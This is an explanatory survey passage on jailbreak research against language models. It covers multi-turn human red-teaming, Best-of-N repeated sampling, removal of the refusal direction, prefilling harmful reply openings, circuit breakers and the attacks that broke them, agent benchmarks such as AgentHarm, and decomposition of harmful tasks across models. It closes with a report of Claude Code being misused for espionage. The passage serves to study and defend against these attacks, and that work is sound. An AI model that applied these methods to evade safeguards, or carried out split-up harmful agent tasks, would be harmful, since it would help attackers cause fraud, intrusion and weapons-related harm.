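By then, several teams had built defenses that automated attacks could rarely get past. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers from Scale AI attack four of these defenses, all protecting Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 harmful requests, a tester had up to 30 minutes and unlimited turns. If the first tester only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected the result, another tester started from scratch.

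The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defenses with reported attack success rates in the single digits. On the three open-source defenses, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

The human attackers had many turns and the automated ones had only one, so the study doesn't separate the effect of using humans from the effect of allowing more turns. About 92% of the successful attacks on these requests used more than one turn, but that doesn't show how many would have failed in one. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates and suggest a follow-up that restricts human testers to a single turn.

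The result still counts against judging a defense by automated single-turn attacks alone. Those attacks didn't rank the defenses correctly. Cygnet, a commercial system, had done better against them than a related open-source defense, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often.

The testers also tried a model trained with unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge and not just teach refusal. Most of them had no biology background and found the biology questions harder than the other requests, but they still recovered answers that the automated attacks had missed, so some of the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

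Later work supports the idea that the number of turns matters in itself. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, a range of single-turn attacks had an average success rate of only 3.8% against this defense. Automated Crescendo attacks bypassed it, though the study covered only ten goals. Defenses need to be trained and tested on multi-turn attacks, and safeguards around the model need to check the whole conversation.

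### Cisco's tests in 2026

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into chatbots and biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering conversations gradually. OpenAI's own tests had reportedly shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT.

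Published accounts of the five-turn test don't include the number of failed conversations, so the test is evidence that such jailbreaks exist, but not of how often they work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* includes success rates of 8% to 88%, but these match the figures in a broader Cisco study from May that was not specifically about biological weapons.

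*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
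| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly level on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 did more than twice as badly over several turns. Amazon's models did better over several turns than on single prompts, which would be strange if a conversation simply gave the attacker more chances. But the two tests used different sets of attacks, so the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. The two Grok rows are easier to compare because only the reasoning setting changed. Reasoning helped there, as it had in Rivasseau's cipher tests.

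Crescendo was the least successful of five multi-turn strategies, at 20% across all the models, and role-play was the most successful, at 30%. These rates are per attack, and there were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

Conley and Chang want developers to publish single-turn and multi-turn results side by side, broken down by strategy, and to review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models they tested exceeded that threshold. They also conclude that protection has to come partly from outside the model. Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion because the findings feed into its own security product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The study tested models without the filters a finished product would have, so it can't show how much those filters already help.

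### Best-of-N jailbreaking

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99% of the time will comply one time in a hundred. If every try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1%, 100 tries succeed 63% of the time, and 300 tries succeed 95% of the time.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on repeated attempts. Software makes small random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters, and keeps sending new versions until one draws a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked once in plain text. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it reached 50% within 100 tries, for $9, and 89% within 10,000. The method also worked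 on models that take images or speech.

After 500 tries, success rates on three leading models were 3.5 to 22 times as high with the random changes as when the software resent the unchanged text. But the attack doesn't seem to produce wording that works reliably. Text prompts that had succeeded once worked again only about 30% of the time when the team resent them, and there was no clear link between the kind of change and the kind of request.

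### Why more tries bring diminishing returns

If every request had the same 1% chance of success per try, an attacker would succeed on practically all of them within 1,000 tries. Real success rates climb much more slowly, because some requests are far harder than others.

Suppose that a test has 100 requests. Ten succeed on 9% of tries and the other 90 on 0.1%, so the average is still about 1%. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the ten easy ones but on only about nine of the hard ones. The total is 19%, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance per try. Further tries go mostly to the hard requests, and after 1,000 tries the total is 67%.

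With a wide enough spread of difficulty, the result is close to a power law:

−log(success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halves the left-hand side. The formula resembles the many-shot one but has a different cause. Each example added to a many-shot prompt changes what the model is likely to write, whereas repeated tries leave the chance of success on any given request unchanged. The power law here comes from averaging over requests with different chances of success.

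In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with the data from Hughes and colleagues. Success on each request followed the formula for independent tries. They also proved that, for a large number of tries, the average follows a power law only if enough requests have success rates very close to zero, in the right proportions. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it fits the theory, because its success rate rose faster than a power law when every request succeeded within the tries allowed and none were extremely hard.

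*Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that difficulty follows a log-normal distribution and that the curve only resembles a power law. The disagreement matters little for modest forecasts. Hughes and colleagues used results from the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. It matters more for predicting the success rate after a million tries.

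### Testing and defending against repetition

In the example with 100 requests, trying each request once gives a success rate of about 1% both for the model with ten easy requests and for the model on which every request is equally hard. But with 100 tries per request, attacks would succeed on 19% of requests for the first model and 63% for the second. Developers therefore need to try each request many times and record a separate rate for each. Schaeffer and colleagues found that forecasting from the spread of those rates takes far fewer tries than fitting a curve to the average, at least on simulated data. OpenAI partly addresses the problem with single tries by crediting a model only if it resists all of n attempts.

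Making the model itself more robust lowers the attack's success rate but may not be enough. After 10,000 tries, the attack's success rate was 52% against a model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% against a similar model without them.

A classifier that checks the output can do more, because every harmful answer has to get past it. If it independently catches 99% of harmful answers, an attacker's chance of success per try falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is then about 1% instead of 63%, and the attacker needs 10,000 tries to get back to 63%. In practice a classifier's mistakes aren't independent, and it may repeatedly miss the same kind of harmful answer.

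Account monitoring can also stop this attack early, because thousands of near-identical requests are conspicuous. That protection weakens when attackers combine methods, because they need fewer requests. By itself, a many-shot prompt with 100 examples worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues added random variations to it, they reached a 74% success rate in 274 tries, while variations alone had needed about 6,000.

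## From mid-2024: what a jailbreak changes inside the model

Researchers developed the attacks described so far mostly by watching what models wrote. GCG also uses gradients, but these only help an attacker choose which token to swap and don't explain why the swap works. In June 2024, two teams studying open models reported that refusal depended on surprisingly little. One traced it largely to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and the other to the first few tokens of the reply.

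### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. This list is a vector, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the further an activation extends in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

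Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

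r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as the topic, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies along the first entry. Removing it from a harmful request at (6, 3) gives (0, 3), leaving the second entry unchanged. Adding it to a harmless request at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which is where harmful requests usually lie. In a real model, the direction involves all the entries.

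The models complied with many harmful requests they had previously refused when the team removed the direction, and refused harmless requests when the team added it. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses might be dangerous. Because the team changed the activations directly and the behavior followed, this is evidence that the direction causes refusal and is not just correlated with it.

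Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, which supports the view that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. But scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Refusal also didn't always depend on the direction alone. After the direction was removed, the smallest Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its usual one.

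The team then tested what an adversarial suffix does to this direction. They gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests in three versions: plain, with a working suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The direction was strongly present in the plain requests and those with random suffixes, but with the working suffix it was about as weak as in harmless requests. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the words of the request, but the working suffix shifted their attention to itself.

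Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes from one suffix on one model. Ball and colleagues later studied suffix transfer in four models, and their results suggest the same conclusion.

The direction also appears in newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) located it in Qwen3-14B, where removing it produced a 91% attack success rate, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted it from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction requires access to the weights, so it threatens open-weight models, whose refusals people could already remove by fine-tuning. An attacker who can only send prompts has to suppress the direction indirectly, as the suffix did.

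### More than one direction

Subtracting averages yields only one direction per layer and token position, even if others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched with gradients instead. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any mixture of the directions in a set also controlled refusal.

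Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers mix them. When the team removed one direction, another could weaken in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that stayed the same when the others were removed, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these together made the model comply more, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original single direction. They also computed suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defense that protects only the direction found by averaging could therefore miss some suffixes.

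Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a request is too vague or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. A single direction is therefore a good approximation of what controls how often a model refuses, though it leaves out much of what the model represents when it does.

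### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal itself or harm, with refusal as the consequence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three open models represent the two separately.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At the first point, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. At the second, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Without the formatting tokens, Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

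Pushing a model's activations along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction could make it refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". The harmfulness direction had changed the model's assessment of the request, and the refusal direction had only made the model more likely to say no.

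The team used the harmfulness signal to examine prompts that had jailbroken the models. The table gives the share of these prompts that the models' activations still marked as harmful. The "ready-made prompts" are jailbreak texts into which an attacker inserts a request, as forum users did with DAN.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
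| Ready-made prompt | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

Suffixes mostly suppressed refusal while the request still registered as harmful inside the model. Persuasive prompts were more likely to make the request register as harmless, which may be why they are hard to filter. Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard model, detected between 0% and 18% of them. Reading the chatbot's own harmfulness signal caught many that Llama Guard missed, although on Qwen2 this method did much worse than Llama Guard with ready-made prompts.

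Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found that the activations of jailbreak prompts tend to start near those of plainly harmful requests in the early layers and drift towards those of harmless ones in later layers. This is consistent with the idea that the model detects the harm first and the jailbreak affects what happens next.

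### Safety a few tokens deep

The second finding of June 2024 concerns the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and went through the answers one token at a time. At each position they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

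D = Σ p(chat) × log( p(chat) / p(base) )

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible openings, one that agrees and one that refuses. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the chat model 0.01 and 0.99, D is about 2.2. If the base model's probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1 further into the answer, but the chat model's are now 0.88 and 0.12, D is only 0.002.

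The real models showed this pattern. The difference between the chat model and the base model was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Starting a reply with the opening words of a refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with a short apology and a statement that it could not help, the rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent many harmful answers just by making that opening likely.

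The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

If safety training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that opening, at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 45% to 0.09%. The model looks safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who can make the answer start with that opening still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

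This explains why attackers try to get the model to start its reply agreeably. Wei and colleagues asked for such an opening directly, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes one likely. Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's reply, which is simpler still. The Llama 2 chat model gave a harmful completion 42% of the time when its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when it began with the first 40. Repeated sampling can exploit the same weakness, because a model that usually opens with a refusal will occasionally start some other way.

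Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. The example replies that people write for training don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

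The refusal direction and the shallow training are probably two descriptions of the same event. Arditi and colleagues measured their direction at the formatting tokens immediately before the reply's first token, and in a chat model that doesn't reason first, the decision to refuse has to form around that point.

### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 unnatural examples, many of which started with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows the attack success rates before and after this training.

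| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a standard comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the attack it most resembled. It cut GCG's success rate by only half, perhaps because a suffix stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the answer after the opening. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. A separate change to the fine-tuning process, which kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, reduced the success of one such attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. That could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it can't stop someone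 who has the weights.

Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with versions trained the ordinary way. Staged training suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary training did, and it made the models more robust when an attacker supplied the opening of the reply.

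A model may already have the signal it needs to refuse partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the formatting tokens that normally start a reply were inserted into the middle of a harmful one, the activations at those tokens clearly marked the text as harmful. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. Safety training seems to take effect at these formatting tokens, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

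### Circuit breakers

After leading the work on GCG, Zou worked with Phan and other colleagues on a defense that tried to prevent harmful answers without relying on a refusal at the start (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024). The idea was that every attack, whatever its form, has to bring the model into an internal state from which it can write harmful text, so the defense makes that state unusable.

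Training uses harmful answers and ordinary conversations, with a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmful text, it minimizes

max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so lowering it in training turns the new activations away from those that used to produce harmful text. On ordinary text, training keeps the new activations close to the old ones. If the model starts a harmful answer, its activations are diverted and the answer breaks down, which can happen at any token.

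With circuit breakers, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten tests, including nine kinds of attack. The success rate for supplying the start of a harmful answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Other researchers had trained a version of Mistral 7B specifically against GCG, and it resisted GCG slightly better than the version with circuit breakers (7.8% against 11.2%). But prompts transferred from TAP still broke it 68.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the circuit-breaker version.

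General ability fell by less than 1%, but Llama 3's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on a sample of real users' conversations.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported the first break within weeks. It repeated one of the original white-box tests, in which the attacker replaces input tokens with freely chosen vectors. Using a better search and several answers per request, it raised the success rates on the two original models from the 9.6% and 15.7% first reported to 100% on both. The attack is impossible through a normal chat window, and it also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, but the result shows that the harmful states were still reachable and that the first evaluation had been too weak.

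Attacks through ordinary text also got past circuit breakers. Scale AI's human testers and Best-of-N jailbreaking both succeeded, and in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks did. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In their own tests, circuit breakers trained on one category of harm protected best against similar categories. The defense generalizes across attacks better than refusal training does, but it still depends on the harmful text resembling the examples it was trained on.

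Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, addressed a different weakness, which is that safety depends heavily on a few parts of the network. Their training gradually switches off the neurons on which refusal most depends, so that other parts have to take over. In four models, this made removing the refusal direction much less effective and improved resistance to many prompt-based jailbreaks. The fragility that Arditi and colleagues found therefore seems avoidable and partly a result of how developers train models.

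### Role-play, ciphers and long conversations

Both accounts fit suffixes well. They fit other jailbreaks less evenly.

The closest evidence on role-play comes from Zhao and colleagues' test of ready-made prompts. Both Llama models internally represented the requests as harmful every time but still complied. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, in which the instruction to play along outweighs the training to refuse. But Qwen2 represented the requests as harmful in only about half the cases, so the same kind of prompt may work differently on different models.

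Long conversations seem to weaken the model's recognition of harm itself. In the multi-turn study, Microsoft researchers used single-turn examples to train a probe to distinguish the activations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, and it was more than 99% accurate on new examples. They then took the final answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and, without changing the answers, varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. With more of the conversation included, the probe generally classified fewer of the words in the answer as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When a direct request for the same material replaced the conversation, the probe rated the answer as much more harmful.

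The effect looks like mismatched generalization, since the model had learned to associate harm with blunt requests. A shallow opening doesn't explain it, because nothing forces the reply to begin in a particular way. Alternatively, the probe may have missed a harm signal that takes a different form in conversations, because it was trained only on single-turn text.

The attack generally still worked when the team pasted a whole conversation into one message, and the probe's results were nearly identical. In practice, an attacker needs the separate turns because otherwise they would have to write the model's half of the conversation themselves.

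There is less internal evidence on ciphers. Schwinn and Geisler mention testers who got past circuit breakers by spacing out the harmful text, which suggests that a defense trained on normal spelling can miss the same content in an odd form. Rivasseau's finding that reasoning restores refusals is consistent with this. But neither result shows whether a model detects harm while it is working in the cipher.

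### Refusal in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the decision to refuse could form anywhere in that chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affected the outcome.

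In one model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether it would refuse. On a request about identity theft, the model refused every time its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for this, and nearly always complied when the reasoning began as if the model itself were trying to work out how the crime is done. This resembles the shallow safety of ordinary chat models, except that it occurs at the start of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

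Removing the refusal direction still increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the four models' scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the two influences in one of these models, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. "Steering" here means pushing the activations away from refusal.

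| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked better once the original reasoning was removed, so that reasoning had been helping the model refuse. Reasoning written under steering produced compliance in nearly half the cases by itself. Refusal in this model therefore depended on both the activations and the written reasoning. That makes refusal harder to disable by changing activations alone, but it also lets an attacker target the reasoning.

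Reasoning doesn't always protect a model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the chain of thought and found that in poorly aligned models it dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* exploits a different weakness by diluting the refusal signal with a long stretch of harmless reasoning.

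All these measurements come from open models, mostly with 20 billion weights or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading closed models because they can't access the activations. Yang and colleagues point out that the companies also don't release the models' reasoning unaltered.

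## From mid-2024: harmful tasks with several steps, and which steps need a jailbreak

Most jailbreak tests check whether a model will give one harmful answer. But a harmful project usually takes several steps, and a chatbot will help with many of them without a jailbreak. For example, someone advertising holiday cottages that don't exist needs a website, a booking form and emails in three languages, all ordinary requests. They may also want 50 fake guest reviews and a message to talk a worried customer out of calling the bank. Those two requests reveal the fraud, and a well-trained model will probably refuse them.

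The swindler can try to jailbreak the model, send the two requests to a weaker model that doesn't refuse, or write the texts by hand. Fake reviews take little skill, so the weaker model or writing by hand would be enough. A jailbreak matters most when a step is openly harmful and too hard for both the attacker and any unguarded model the attacker can use.

### Agents given the whole task

An attacker doesn't need to split up a task if the model accepts all of it. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) measured how often that happens with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account. They wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and turned them into 440 by varying the amount of detail and guidance. Each task needs two to eight tools, which the team simulated. In one, the agent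 must find a forger online and email an order for a fake passport. Every task also has a harmless version, used to measure how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse. In the harmless version of the passport task, the agent writes to a consulate about a lost passport.

The score comes mostly from fixed checks, such as whether the email went to the right address. It includes partial credit, so 60% doesn't mean that an agent finished 60% of the tasks. The jailbreak was a single fixed text written for chatbots, which the team adapted slightly for agents.

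| Model | Refused, plain request | Score, plain request | Refused, with jailbreak | Score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

Mistral Large 2 carried out the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and scored slightly lower with one. The smaller GPT-4o mini refused only 22% of the requests made without a jailbreak. Claude and Gemini scored much higher with the jailbreak than without it.

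The jailbroken agents could still complete the tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, against 82% on harmless versions of the same tasks, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% against 89.9%. Other studies have found that jailbreaks often reduce a model's accuracy, so this may hold only for easy tasks. These tasks were deliberately simple, and emailing a simulated forger involves much less than actually obtaining a passport.

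Here too, repetition helped the jailbreak, raising Claude's score from 65% to 80% when the team ran it five times on each task and kept the best result. Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate under the jailbreak from 14% to 89% and Claude's from 17% to 67%, though nobody had adapted the jailbreak to get around the instruction.

Some refusals came partway through a task. For example, GPT-4o might begin the work and then send a respectful message where the task called for an abusive one. Refusing a single step can therefore stop a task even after the agent has accepted it.

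### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed how an attacker can get past such a step without a jailbreak. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but malicious one. The attacker gives the hard part to a leading model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the malicious part to a weaker model that will comply.

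In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw, of the kind someone might slip into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open model then added the flaw. The team used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and had the flaw. For comparison, each weak model also did the whole task alone, in one go or in separate steps. The table gives the better of those two results.

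| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. The gain was largest for Llama 2 70B, which could often edit a good program but rarely write one. Llama 2 13B apparently struggled even to edit one, while the two Mistral models already managed about a quarter of the tasks unaided. Working in steps without a second model barely helped Llama 2 70B and made the Mistral models worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the stronger model's work, not from splitting the task into steps.

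When a task is hard for a person to split, the weak model can split it. It writes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples.

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse, because it never has to write anything harmful. Testing one model at a time would miss this, so they advise developers to test combinations of models and to keep testing after release, since any new model might supply a skill that attackers had lacked. The evidence has limits, because Claude 3 Opus wrote the test problems, GPT-4 judged the results, and no security expert checked the programs. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but the exact figures are less certain.

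### Decomposition compared with jailbreaks

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A test of whether decomposition gets an attacker further than a jailbreak needs questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that existing tests rarely met both conditions. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading collection on dangerous knowledge. The team also objected that strong models such as GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper.

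They therefore had a model write thousands of harmful multiple-choice questions and kept about 1% of them. Safety-trained models refused these questions, weak models usually got them wrong, and several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the solution. This left 50 questions on biology, and the team made another 15 on cybersecurity.

In the decomposition attack, a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, turned each question into several innocent-looking ones, sent them to the strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. Four jailbreaks, including PAIR and Crescendo, had the same limit of 12 calls to the strong model. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly with the most successful jailbreak for each model and with the team's improved version of decomposition.

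| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Decomposition had its biggest advantage against GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Against Gemini, which was easy to jailbreak, it did worse than a jailbreak. When the model was willing to answer the original question, decomposition also did worse than asking directly. Splitting a question loses some accuracy, so it helps mainly when the model would otherwise refuse.

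GPT-5's replies account for only about 20 percentage points of the 51% score. The small model got about 30% when it answered the sub-questions itself, and random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The small model also saw the answer options while writing the sub-questions, so it could ask about each one in turn, whereas someone planning real harm has no such list.

How much the strong model adds depends on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3 235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions with or without GPT-5's help. An attacker with a good enough open model may need neither a jailbreak nor decomposition.

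Decomposition helped less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused far fewer of them to begin with. An attacker gains little by disguising a request the model would answer anyway. The comparison is rough because there were only 15 questions.

### Splitting up agents' tasks

Multiple-choice questions test what a model will reveal, but an attacker may want it to take actions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which has 253 tasks for agents working with real office software such as databases, file storage and a chat service. The tasks include falsifying audit records, changing invoices and stealing data. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine steps, with an average of six. The agent did one step at a time, with its conversation cleared after each, so only its changes to files and records carried over.

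Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each one whole. When given the same tasks in steps, these agents refused at some point in 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the whole tasks, but splitting them still doubled its success rate, from 16% to 32%. Smaller steps are probably easier as well as less suspicious. For every agent, most of the remaining failures on split tasks were mistakes, not refusals.

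An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the whole tasks, though it never refused one. An attacker therefore has a reason to try a more capable model, even one that refuses.

These figures apply to tasks that can be split. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks so that no single step would be harmful, and three safeguard models, shown the steps one at a time, labeled about 97% of them harmless. The benchmark can't show how many real projects can be split this way. The team also didn't test whether a company watching the account would have noticed the pattern.

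### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computers at about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

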